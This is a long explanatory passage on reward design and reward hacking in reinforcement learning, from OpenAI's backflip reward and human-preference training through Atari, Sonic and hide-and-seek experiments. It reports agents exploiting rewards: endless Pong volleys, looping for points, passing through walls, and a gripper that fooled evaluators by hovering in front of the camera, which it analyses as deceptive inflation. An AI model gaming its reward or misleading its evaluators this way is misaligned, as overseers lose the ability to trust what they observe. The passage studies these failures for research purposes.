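In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI reported that the researchers had also spent two hours writing a backflip reward of their own, and printed the code. Written as a formula, it is

reward = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1w + 0.05s)

Here b is the speed at which the torso rotates backward, h is the height of the top of the torso, w measures how hard the motors drive the joints, and s is the speed at which the robot moves backward. OpenAI does not explain why it chose these terms, but the mechanics of a flip suggest reasons for most of them.

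The main term in the reward is the spin, b. Its sum over time is the angle the torso has turned, so each full backward turn adds reward and turning forward subtracts it. On its own, b gives no net reward for rocking back and forth, just as a reward for net progress gives a boat nothing for shuttling between two squares. But it also rewards rolling over on the floor as much as flipping in the air.

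The reward for turning increases with the torso's height h. At Hopper's starting height of 1.25 meters, the height term increases the reward for spin by 37.5 percent.

The term w multiplies each motor's torque by the velocity of its joint and sums the three products. It is positive when the motors push the joints in the direction they are already moving, as in a powerful kick off the ground. A designer would have trouble guessing this term from the standard reward, which penalizes large motor forces. The last term, s, adds a small bonus for drifting backward during the turn.

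If Hopper spins backward at 5 radians per second at its starting height, with w = 2 and s = 1, it earns

5 × (1 + 0.375 + 0.2 + 0.05) = 8.125 points per step

With the same spin at a height of half a meter, and with w and s at zero, Hopper earns 5.75. If it stands still, it earns nothing at any height, because the formula multiplies the bonuses by the spin. If the formula simply added 0.3h to the reward, Hopper would collect 0.375 points at every step for standing at its starting height, the kind of steady reward that kept the boat in its lagoon.

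Even a designer who thinks of all four terms cannot derive 0.3 or 0.1 from the idea of a backflip. Designers usually train an agent, watch it and change the numbers, which probably took much of the two hours. The formula also has no term for leaving the ground or landing on the foot. The designer has to hope that jumping and landing well turn out to be the best way to keep spinning, whereas a person comparing clips can prefer the ones with a good landing.

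In *Text2Reward* (2023), a language model also wrote a backflip reward for Hopper, without seeing any results first. Its code rewards fast rotation of the ankle joint in either direction, subtracts 100 points whenever the top of the robot sinks below 1.25 meters, and penalizes moving backward ten times as heavily as it rewards moving forward at the same speed. OpenAI's formula rewards rotation of the torso in one direction only, has no height threshold, and gives a bonus for moving backward. Without training any agents, it would be hard to predict which reward produces the better flip, or whether either produces one at all.

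### A fair comparison?

OpenAI acknowledges that the robot trained on the written reward also did a backflip, but calls it "a lot less elegant" than the one from human feedback. The example therefore supports the claim that human feedback can be quicker than writing a reward and can give a better-looking result, but it does not show reward hacking or a written reward failing.

Christiano and colleagues had made a stronger claim in the June version of their paper, where they wrote that it was unclear how anyone would engineer a reward for behaviors such as the backflip. OpenAI published a six-line reward for the backflip that same month. In the version for that year's NIPS conference, they instead called these behaviors "hard-to-specify", which the two hours of work do support.

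The time saved was small, an hour or somewhat more, not counting the work of building the feedback system. Leaving out that work is reasonable if people go on to use the system for many tasks.

The judgment about elegance is weaker evidence because it rests on one example and two short animations. OpenAI gives no count of successful flips and had no outside judges rate them. The researchers who developed the method also gave the feedback for the backflip and judged the two flips themselves. The comparison also favors human feedback because a person choosing between clips can reward elegance, while the formula has no term for it. But this is also the best argument for the method, since people often care about qualities they can't put into a formula.

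In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) present the backflip as something people with no technical experience can teach. They write that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was enough in some cases, and give backflips as an example. But the paper the three co-wrote states that its authors gave the feedback for the backflip. Contractors taught most of the standard robot tasks, which is evidence that non-experts can use the method, but the backflip doesn't show this.

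In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), other researchers gave six outside participants 30 minutes each to teach Hopper a backflip. They made videos of the resulting policies because the standard reward cannot measure a flip. The study, which also covered two other robots, found that agents did better with feedback from experts than from non-experts. If that holds for backflips, the 2017 result probably looked better because the feedback came from the method's inventors rather than from ordinary users.

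Human comparisons did less well in a 2019 test. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* trained one agent with TRPO on a hand-coded backflip reward, another with the method of Christiano and colleagues, and a third with a new method that combines a video with human ratings. It then counted how many backflips each agent did in eight seconds. The new method roughly matched the hand-coded reward and clearly beat the comparisons at an equal amount of human feedback, so the comparisons also did worse than the hand-coded reward. The measures favored the hand-coded reward, since one of them was the score its agent had trained to maximize, and counting flips doesn't measure how they look. Still, OpenAI offered no measurement of its own.

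*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) replaced the human judge with OpenAI's backflip reward formula, which Christiano and colleagues had written. A program used the formula to score two runs of the robot, chose the run with the higher score, and skipped pairs whose scores were too close. The formula can replace a human judge only because it distinguishes better backflips from worse ones reasonably well.

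Both approaches, in their 2017 form, can fail on harder tricks. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used 300 human answers to teach Hopper to turn over twice in a single jump. Rewarding this double flip requires keeping track of how many turns the robot has already made, and an agent whose reward depended only on the present moment failed to learn it. The reward model that Christiano and colleagues used for robots and OpenAI's formula both take in only one moment at a time. Human judgments helped with the double flip only once the reward model had a memory, and a programmer could also give a written reward a memory by adding a counter.

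### Half-Cheetah on one leg

Christiano and colleagues used the same settings to train a second simulated robot, Half-Cheetah, to move forward while standing on one leg. Half-Cheetah is a flat, two-legged runner whose usual task is to move to the right as fast as possible. The training took 800 comparisons and, again, less than an hour of the researchers' time.

The evidence that the robot learned to move forward on one leg is a video. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" does not report how fast the robot moved or how much of the time it kept the other leg off the ground, and it describes no attempt to write a reward for this behavior by hand. It would be easy to draft one that gives points for forward speed and a penalty whenever the wrong foot touches the floor. But an agent could satisfy that reward by sliding on its belly, and the designer would then have to add another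 term.

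## Atari games and a simulated gripper: where human judgments helped and where they failed

Because a video of a robot on one leg is hard to grade, Christiano and colleagues also tested their method on fifteen standard tasks that already had written rewards. They hid those rewards from the agent and used them only to score the results.

On each task, the researchers compared training on human judgments with ordinary training on the true reward and with training on synthetic labels, which come from a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Because the program makes no mistakes, a gap between the results from synthetic and human labels points to a problem with the human judgments, while a gap between synthetic labels and ordinary training points to a problem with the method.

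### Hiding the task

An agent can pick up hints about its task even without a reward. Atari games display the score, and a reward model that sees the screen could learn to read it. Christiano and colleagues therefore blacked out the score in every game. They also covered the count of enemy ships in the shooting game BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro.

The researchers also hid the endings of episodes, as they had with the backflip. An Atari game still restarted when the player ran out of lives, but the learning algorithm received no signal of this and treated the play as one continuous episode. In the robot tasks, the researchers replaced the early endings with a penalty in the true reward, and an agent trained on comparisons could learn about the penalty only from the answers to those comparisons.

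Such a penalty is itself a hand-written reward and can be badly chosen. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, treated episode endings the same way. Its agents never learned to come up for air in the submarine game Seaquest. The researchers attributed this partly to the penalty for ending a game being smaller than the reward the agent gained from extra time shooting enemies underwater.

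The standard robot tasks also subtract reward for large motor torques. Christiano and colleagues dropped these penalties because people can't see torques in a video clip. This made the test fairer to the human judges, but it also removed a part of the written rewards that people could not have taught by watching.

### Eight simulated robots

The eight robot tasks ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a four-legged robot called Ant run. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents performed nearly as well as ordinarily trained ones on all eight, though their training was less stable. Depending on the task, human answers were anywhere from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient.

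With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behavior that usually comes before high reward, which works like reward shaping. In the conference version of the paper, they add that the difference might also come from the scale of the rewards or from the bonus for random actions.

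Human judgments clearly beat synthetic labels on Ant. The researchers had told the contractors to prefer clips where the robot stood upright, and to compare speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The result is good evidence that the upright rule was useful but weaker evidence for human judgment, because the researchers wrote the rule. A larger bonus in the written reward might have worked as well.

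The other instructions were similarly specific. For Hopper, contractors were to look first at how far the robot's center moved to the right and to use its height as a tiebreaker. For a robot arm that had to reach a red dot, the instructions explained how to weigh time spent near the dot against time far from it. The contractors were largely applying a written rule by eye. Their success shows that people can pass on a known goal through a few hundred choices, but it did not test goals that nobody can put into words.

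Each result with human feedback also comes from a single run, whereas the other robot results are averages of five. Single runs can mislead; for example, *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes an independent attempt to rebuild the method in which one test was to move a dot to the middle of a square. Rahtz had settings that seemed to work, but the agent succeeded in only one of three repeat runs with them.

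### Seven Atari games

The Atari games required far more feedback, 5,500 human comparisons each. With two 25-step clips per comparison, these covered 275,000 steps, or about 0.6 percent of the 50 million training steps. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons much further would save little money.

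The results were more mixed than for the robots. In BeamRider and Pong, training with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or nearly matched ordinary training. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents with synthetic labels eventually got near that level but learned more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot without ever reaching it. Human answers usually worked about as well as synthetic labels or slightly worse, and it often took 5,500 human answers to do about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels. The researchers suspected that human answers were less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other, and worked at an uneven pace, which could bunch the answers around a few situations.

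Human judgments helped most clearly in Enduro. The player has to overtake other cars, and an agent that starts with random movements rarely manages it. Ordinary A2C training therefore made little progress, and synthetic labels did not solve the problem. Human judges rewarded any progress toward passing a car, so the agent had something to learn from before it could overtake. It ended up well ahead of ordinary A2C training, and Leike and colleagues called the results superhuman in DeepMind's announcement.

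OpenAI's explanation for such wins, that the human "shapes the reward better than whoever wrote the environment's reward", is only partly right for Enduro. According to the 2017 paper, the agent did about as well as agents trained with deep Q-learning (DQN), an older algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Ibarz and colleagues later scored about 1,600 points in Enduro using DQN with synthetic labels, while the 2017 A2C agent had scored 0 with synthetic labels. The game's score was therefore enough to train an algorithm that explored better, and the human judges had made up for a weakness of A2C.

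In Qbert, a character hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes their colors. The agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues thought short clips of the game might be confusing and hard to judge. Results with synthetic labels support this explanation. Ibarz and colleagues report that the 2017 agent scored about 13,000 points with 5,500 of these labels, so the method could learn Qbert from comparisons if the answers were good enough.

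Ibarz and colleagues also found that human answers did not capture small differences over short stretches of Qbert, such as whether the character had covered one tile or two. Over longer stretches, the reward model still agreed well with the score. Their agents had also learned from an expert player's demonstrations, which helped a great deal in this game.

### Keeping level with traffic

In another Enduro experiment, the researchers taught the agent to drive alongside other cars instead of passing them. This goal conflicts with the game's score, so no agent could have learned it from the score. Training took about 1,300 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves, and four million frames of play. The agent learned to stay almost exactly level with moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, although changes in the background confused it.

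According to the notes with Rahtz's code, the reproduced method also used human preferences to teach an agent to stay alongside other cars. This result is therefore better supported than the backflip, for which the evidence from other researchers is mixed. However, the result does not show that a written reward would have failed. Enduro displays the number of cars left to pass, and a designer who could read that number might have penalized every change in it.

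### Endless volleys in Pong

The first exploit of a learned reward appeared in a test where Christiano and colleagues collected all their human comparisons at the beginning of training. They fitted the reward model to these comparisons and then trained the policy on it. In Pong, some of the resulting agents avoided losing points but did not try to score. They hit the ball back and forth in extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of movements.

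The program judged the clips in this test, so there was no human error. The problem was that the early clips came from an agent that could barely play. Such an agent often misses the ball and rarely scores, so its clips probably showed many lost points and few winning ones. The researchers write that the reward model captures only part of the true reward in these conditions. Leike and colleagues add that its reward estimates may be too high for situations nobody has judged.

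An agent might prefer an endless volley even to winning if, for example, the reward model subtracts 1 for a lost point and gives 0 for everything else. The volley and a won point both earn 0, but winning leads to a new serve. If the agent loses one serve in ten, each new serve lowers its expected reward by 0.1, so the best policy is never to end the volley. This reward is misspecified like the boat's, except that a neural network learned it from correct answers.

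The fix is to keep asking people to compare clips while the policy changes. Once the agent can return the ball reliably, some pairs will show a volley next to a winning shot, and people's answers will teach the reward model that winning is better. They need the comparison because a 1.7-second clip of an endless volley looks like good play on its own. If the agent has stopped scoring, there may be no winning shot to compare with the volley, and more questions will help only after the agent hits one by chance.

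Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue throughout training. But the feedback helps only if the judgments are right, and the simulated gripper is an example of what can happen when they are wrong.

### The gripper in front of the camera

In its June 2017 announcement, OpenAI reported on a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged its attempts from video, and the robot placed its gripper between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Krakovna and colleagues credit the example to the human-preferences paper, but that paper includes no grasping task. The announcement describes the case in a few sentences and one animation, and does not give the number of comparisons used in training or how often the robot did this.

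OpenAI wrote that the policy tricked the evaluators, but it could do this without a plan. In an image taken from one side, a gripper in front of an object can look nearly the same as a gripper around it. People rewarded clips that looked like a grasp, the reward model learned to do the same, and the policy learned to produce such clips. Moving in front of an object is also much easier than picking it up, so a learning agent will probably discover it first.

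Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a mathematical account of this problem and mention the robot hand as an early example. In their model, evaluators see only part of what happens, form a belief about the rest, and judge a run by the return they expect given that belief. If G is the true return of a run, G_obs is the return the evaluator expects after seeing it. The overestimation error is the amount by which appearances flatter the run:

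E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a miss is worth 0, and that an evaluator who sees the gripper overlapping the object believes it is a grasp with a probability of 70 percent. Both behaviors then have

G_obs = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The evaluator believes that a hovering gripper and a real grasp are each worth 0.7, which overestimates hovering by 0.7 and underestimates the grasp by 0.3. The reward model learns from these beliefs, so it rewards both behaviors equally, and the agent learns the easier one, as in the gridworld boat race.

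Lang and colleagues proved a more general result for cases where the same situation always produces the same picture. With unlimited comparisons, the standard method favors the policy that looks best to the evaluator. If that policy is not actually the best one, it either appears to perform better than it does, gives up some real performance to look better to the evaluator, or does both. They call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification.

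The repair for Pong would not have worked here, because more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for evaluators to judge depth. In the example, the lines might raise the evaluator's confidence to 95 percent for a real grasp and lower it to 5 percent for a hovering gripper. The rewards would then be 0.95 and 0.05, so the agent would gain little by hovering.

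This works for depth, but a picture may not show other things, such as how firmly the gripper holds the object. The designers also have to notice the trick before they can choose a cue that exposes it. Warning the evaluators without improving the picture would not be enough, because they still couldn't tell real grasps from fake ones. If they believed that only one apparent grasp in ten was real, they would give both kinds the same low mark.

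Lang and colleagues also studied a method that keeps the picture unchanged and corrects for what the evaluator is likely to believe. It improved performance in some of their small experiments, but it requires designers to know those beliefs, and even then the evaluator's answers may not contain enough information. In the gripper example, a designer can learn from the answers that the picture is worth 0.7 to the evaluator. Even if the designer also knows the 70 percent belief, that one number isn't enough to work out the separate values of a grasp and a miss, unless other clips distinguish them. The torque penalties caused the same problem in the benchmark tests, where the researchers could avoid it by dropping the penalties.

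### Frozen reward models

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tested exploitation of learned rewards more systematically. They kept six of the seven Atari games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent has to explore for a long time before it earns much. An expert player recorded a few episodes of each game. The agent first learned to imitate these demonstrations, then trained with a version of DQN on a reward model fitted to comparisons. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them at the start. A program with access to the score judged most of the comparisons.

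Combining demonstrations with human comparisons worked fairly well. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and the agents played better than humans in Pong and Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress.

The researchers then took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing feedback, even though fixed rewards should be easier to learn from than changing ones. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed. Researchers later studied this pattern in language models under the name "overoptimization".

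Ibarz and colleagues trace this to the timing of the learned rewards. These rewards matched the score well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, so a reward could arrive a little too early or too late. Suppose a game awards 100 points for picking up a jewel, which then disappears, and the reward model already gives some reward while the character is standing next to it. Picking up the jewel ends this reward, so an agent can collect more by staying beside it for the rest of the game, much as the boat did in its lagoon. The original agent had not exploited this flaw, but a new agent trained from scratch can find it.

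With continuing feedback, the program could mark such behavior down as soon as it became common. Ibarz and colleagues still saw the score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong, but they found lasting exploitation only with frozen models. They concluded that keeping a human in the training loop effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari games.

The evidence supports this better when a program gives the judgments than when a human does. The program used the true score, so an agent could not fool it as the gripper had fooled its evaluators. It also gave judgments after every round of 100,000 steps, whereas human judgments arrived about every six hours, or roughly every twelve rounds. An agent could therefore practice an exploit for more than a million steps before a person saw it.

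### Human shaping in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

Ibarz and colleagues also ran their method with human contractors, once per game at each amount of feedback they tried. In most games the contractors' feedback worked about as well as the program's. It worked better only in BeamRider, probably because the contractors also rewarded useful intermediate steps, as in Enduro the year before. It worked clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because the contractors rewarded intermediate steps there too.

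In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this preference, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit. The instructions for Breakout in the 2017 experiments had listed hitting the ball first among the signs of good play. This is sensible advice for a beginner, but an agent rewarded for each hit may pursue extra hits at the expense of scoring.

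Contractors who watched Montezuma's Revenge marked clips down when the character died, although the game's score does not penalize death. The agent became passive, which works poorly in a game that requires exploration. The contractors also gave the wrong answer in 5 to 10 percent of cases. These mistakes hardly mattered in most games but hurt a lot in this one, where rewards are rare.

Contractors also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. These preferences created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent kept repeating the approved movement without getting anywhere. The researchers had expected the preferences to help in games that are hard to explore.

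## Gym Retro and Montezuma's Revenge: score farming and game bugs

OpenAI kept using written rewards after the human-preferences paper, and in 2018 it published several more cases of game-playing agents earning them in unexpected ways. It gave each case only a caption or a short paragraph, but it published enough technical detail about some of the rewards for readers to work out what went wrong.

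Two of the announcements concern Gym Retro, software that turns old console games into training environments. It succeeded Universe, which OpenAI had found unreliable, partly because it had to read the state of a game off the screen. Gym Retro runs games in emulators, programs that imitate an old console, and can read the console's memory directly. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) explain in *Gotta Learn Fast* that each game has a data file listing where the memory holds quantities such as the score, and a scenario file defining the reward and the conditions that end an episode. Designers could therefore reward anything they could find in memory, but the score was still the obvious choice for a collection that grew to over 1,000 games by May.

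### Loops in two games

While building Gym Retro, OpenAI found "numerous examples" of games in which agents farmed points and neglected the "implicit mission". The agents were rewarded for increasing the score. Two clips show characters in Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance moving in endless loops because this earned points quickly.

The announcement does not name the other games or describe what the two characters were collecting. It also doesn't compare the score from looping with the score from playing the games through, a comparison Clark and Amodei had made for the boat. The loops may have been the best possible way to score, or only the best way the agents had found. But OpenAI mentions no bug in either game and blames the reward, so the loops are best classed as a case of misspecified reward.

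The same kind of reward can work well in other games. In the shooting game Gradius, the player earns points by shooting enemies and survives by dodging. OpenAI reports that algorithms such as PPO do very well in games like this, where points come often and the main challenge is reacting fast. Gradius also scrolls forward by itself, so the player has little chance to farm points by looping through the same area.

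### Paying Sonic to move right

A month earlier, members of the same team had written a reward that loops could not exploit. They needed it for the Retro Contest, in which algorithms had to play unfamiliar levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, a game about a fast-running hedgehog. Sonic has a score of its own, but Nichol and colleagues rewarded the distance the character had moved to the right of its starting point. An agent that reaches the end of a level has a total reward of

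9000 + 1000 × (1 − t / 4500)

Here t is the number of steps the agent has taken, at about 15 steps per second. The first term is the reward for distance, which the researchers scaled so that every level is worth 9,000 points, whatever its length. The second is a bonus for speed, which falls to zero after five minutes. An agent that finishes in one minute, or 900 steps, earns 9,800 points. An agent that loses a life halfway through the level earns 4,500.

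With the position-based reward, moving right adds reward and moving left subtracts it. A character that runs in a loop returns to the same position, so its gains and losses cancel, as they do with potential-based shaping. In Cheese Cat-Astrophe, the character also returned to the same place, but its score had gone up. Both functions reward increases in a number, but only the position decreases when the character turns back.

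This protection creates a difficulty in levels where the player must move backward for a while to advance. In one part of Labyrinth Zone, a player has to go left, losing reward, and then right again before making any new progress. This detour takes an average player 20 to 30 seconds. The PPO agents in Nichol and colleagues' tests discounted rewards at γ = 0.99 per step, so a point 20 seconds (300 steps) away counted as only about 0.05 points. The immediate loss from going left therefore counted far more than the gain after the detour.

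Nichol and colleagues changed the reward for their own PPO and Rainbow agents so that it no longer punished backtracking. These agents earned points only when they got further right than they had been before in the same episode. Suppose a character gains 1,000 points by running right, goes back far enough to lose 400, and then runs right for another 900. The two versions of the reward treat the three stretches differently:

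| Stretch | Original reward | Reward for new progress only |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| Left | −400 | 0 |
| Right again | +900 | +500 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The changed reward still gives the agent nothing for going in a loop, because covering the same ground again is not new progress. It improved performance considerably, but the researchers point out that it gives no information about when or how to go back. A simple script called JERK had a rule for going back. It ran right, jumping at random, and turned left for about five seconds whenever its reward stopped rising. It also repeated its best runs more and more often. JERK did not use the screen image, yet it averaged 1,904 points on the test levels, compared with 1,489 for PPO trained on those levels alone. OpenAI reports that the team that won the contest added another hand-written reward for reaching screens the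 agent had not seen before.

The reward also suited the task partly because the researchers left out levels that were incompatible with it and ended levels before the boss fights. Even so, their best agents averaged 3,128 points, while four human players averaged 7,438. The agents' low scores aren't evidence that the reward was bad, since people did well by the same measure.

### Through the wall

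The Retro Contest announcement ends with a clip of a PPO-trained policy that, according to OpenAI, had found a way through a level's walls, which let it keep moving right and "attain a higher score". "Score" here probably means the contest's reward, which gave nothing for collecting rings or defeating enemies. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* took it to mean Sonic's own score, which rises when the player does either, and that reading makes the case look like the loops in Gym Retro.

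The wall slip is mainly an environment exploit. The designers wanted the character to reach the right-hand end of the level quickly, and their reward was highest for doing that, but the game handled collisions incorrectly. If a programmer made the walls solid, the same reward would again favor the intended route. A similar repair would not help with the loops, because there the character could keep earning points in a game that worked as designed.

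Whether the reward was misspecified is still debatable, because it increased with distance no matter how the character covered it. If a designer wanted agents to play through levels as ordinary players do, the reward omitted that requirement, which is also a misspecification under the broader definition of Krakovna and colleagues. Human speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, slip through walls on purpose, which some competitions allow and others forbid.

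The same game and reward can produce both score farming, which calls for a different reward, and bug exploitation, which calls for fixing the game. Kotaku describes an experiment from early 2018 by Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter, who trained agents on the score in Qbert. In one solution, the agent jumped off the edge of the pyramid so that an enemy followed. It lost a life but earned points and an extra life, so it could repeat the move. In another, the agent triggered a bug between the first two levels that made the platforms blink and pushed the score toward a million.

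After the contest, OpenAI wrote that the winning entries were general learning methods rather than tricks specific to the competition, "suggesting that one can't cheat through this problem". This claim is about the contestants, who could have written code that worked only for Sonic. It does not rule out agents that find bugs by themselves, so it is consistent with the clip of the wall.

### The lesson OpenAI drew in 2018

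Both announcements refer to earlier work without naming the boat. The Retro Contest page calls the wall slip "another example" of how particular reward functions can lead to odd behavior. The Gym Retro page calls the loops a phenomenon OpenAI had discussed before, and concludes that relatively simple reward functions, such as maximizing a game's score, can lead to undesirable behaviors. This explanation is fair for the loops, but it leaves out the game bug behind the wall slip.

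Neither page proposes human feedback or any other remedy. By then OpenAI had published its method for learning from human comparisons, and John Schulman, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, co-wrote both announcements. The 2018 cases can still support an argument for human judgments, but OpenAI did not make that argument when it reported them. That argument would also have needed testing, because a person comparing clips of one or two seconds might not notice a character going around in a loop, as with the endless volleys in Pong.

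The contest page offered recordings of people completing the Sonic levels. OpenAI suggested training agents to learn from these demonstrations, or starting agents at random points along the recorded runs so that they would see more of each level. It presented the recordings as a way to help agents learn, not as protection against exploits.

### One demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge

OpenAI took the idea of starting from recorded play much further in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores chambers, collecting keys and diamonds while avoiding traps. An agent that presses buttons at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, so an agent trained on the score alone rarely starts to learn.

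Tim Salimans and Richard Chen of OpenAI recorded a single demonstration. They were novices at the game, so they used a tool that let them rewind it and correct mistakes. They reached 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play. The agent began training near the end of this recording. Once at least 20 percent of its attempts earned as many points as the demonstrator had from that point, the program moved the starting point back a little. This continued until the agent started at the beginning and played without the demonstration.

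A toy problem in their paper shows why this helps. Suppose an agent must choose correctly between two actions N times in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. Random play needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the reward, about a million for N = 20. If the agent starts one choice before the reward, then two, then three, it has only one new choice to learn each time. The total number of steps then grows with N², which is 400 for N = 20.

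The reward throughout was the game's score, which PPO maximized. The trained agent reached 74,500 points, while the best earlier result in Salimans and Chen's comparison was 41,098. It scored higher than the demonstration it learned from by collecting more diamonds.

The result was fragile. When the researchers made the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the average score fell to 10,000. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so they could not repeat it often enough to measure how reliable the method was. They also could not get the full method to work in two similar games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

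### The key that came back

Nearly nine minutes into its recorded game, the agent benefited from a key that had unexpectedly reappeared. OpenAI published two explanations. The notes accompanying the code, OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), state that the agent learned to "exploit a flaw in the emulator" to make the key reappear, which did not happen in the demonstration. The December 2018 paper instead describes "a feature of the game that was unknown to us", saying that enough time had passed for the key to return and that the agent could then take a different route.

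If an emulator fault made the key return, this was an environment exploit, but if the game's programmers designed the key to return, the agent had found a good strategy that the researchers didn't know. Salimans and Chen do not explain why they changed the description. The later version is probably more reliable because it specifies what makes the key return and appeared in the formal paper. But neither source describes a test, such as waiting for the key on an original Atari console. The case is therefore weak evidence that agents exploit emulators.

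### Can a demonstration prevent exploits?

Whichever explanation is right, the agent did something its demonstrators hadn't shown it and didn't know about. Clark and Amodei had suggested demonstrations as one way to keep the boat on course, but they meant pure imitation, with no score to maximize. Salimans and Chen used their demonstration only to choose where the agent started and to set the score it had to match. Their result shows that including a human demonstration in training is not enough to keep an agent to the demonstrated behavior, but it doesn't refute the case for imitation.

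In the invented boat race, suppose the demonstrator passes the lagoon after 48 seconds, having hit 8 of the 20 targets, and finishes the race in the remaining 72 seconds. From the lagoon on, the demonstrator earns 12 points for the remaining targets plus a bonus b for finishing. A boat that starts at the lagoon and circles for 72 seconds completes six rounds and earns 18 points. If b is less than 6, circling beats the demonstration, and the training program counts it as a success. An agent that has already learned the last part of the course might never try the lagoon, but if it did, it would learn to stay there because circling earns more points.

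OpenAI presented this freedom as an advantage. Its announcement praises the method for optimizing "what we care about — the game score", and for letting the agent find solutions the demonstrator had not considered. In 2016, OpenAI had used the boat to warn against trusting a score like this. The two positions are compatible if the score in Montezuma's Revenge is a better proxy. It may be, since the agent earned its extra points by picking up diamonds, as players are meant to do. Strict imitation would have kept the agent from using the returning key, but also from collecting those diamonds.

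The recorded run can come from an algorithm instead of a person. *Go-Explore* (2019) presents an algorithm of the same name that searches a game for high-scoring runs, then trains an agent on them with Salimans and Chen's method. Irpan (2018) points out that this method requires a simulator that researchers can reset to any state. According to NVIDIA, Go-Explore beat the human world record in Montezuma's Revenge.

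## Hide-and-seek: box surfing and other physics exploits

Unlike Salimans and Chen's work on Montezuma's Revenge, an experiment that another group at OpenAI published in September 2019 used neither a commercial game's built-in score nor a recording of a person playing well. The researchers built a game of hide-and-seek in a physics simulator, wrote a very short reward for it, and had two teams of agents learn by playing against each other. Over hundreds of millions of games, the agents learned to build shelters out of boxes and to break into them with ramps. They also learned to ride on top of the boxes, which the researchers hadn't expected.

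### The game and its reward

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and fixed walls and rooms that the software places at random. Each agent is a sphere that can push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees other agents and objects only if they are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it.

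A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, during which the seekers can't move and nobody earns any reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets 1 point if all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 point if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-by-18-meter square loses 10 points.

Suppose the seekers see nobody for t of the counted steps, then find a hider and keep it in view until the end. Each seeker scores

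−t + (144 − t) = 144 − 2t

If the seekers find a hider at counted step 60, they each score −60 + 84 = +24. If they never find one, they each score −144. Finding a hider one step sooner is worth 2 points to a seeker, however the team does it. The reward doesn't directly depend on boxes, ramps or shelters, so agents will learn to use these only if doing so affects who sees whom.

The researchers trained the agents by self-play, so each agent's opponents were also learning and stayed at about the right level of difficulty. The same neural network controlled every agent on both teams, but each agent acted on its own observations. The learning algorithm was PPO with a discount of γ = 0.998 per step. A hider that fetches a box on the first step of the preparation phase waits 96 steps for its first point, which discounting reduces to 0.998⁹⁶, or about 0.83 points. With the Sonic agents' discount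 of 0.99, it would be worth only 0.38, and preparing a shelter would be harder to learn.

### Six stages

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, the paper on the experiment, divides the training into six stages. Each stage after the first begins when one team learns to defeat the other team's current strategy, so the agents keep setting each other new problems. The paper calls this an autocurriculum. The episode counts come from the paper, except the count for the last stage, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

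| Stage | What the agents learn | Total episodes, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | 100 million |
| Ramp defense | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | 110 million |
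| Box surfing | Seekers ride a box to the shelter | 380 million |
| Surf defense | Hiders lock every box before they build | 458 million |

The researchers had expected ramp defense to be the last stage because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. The seekers started surfing after another 270 million episodes.

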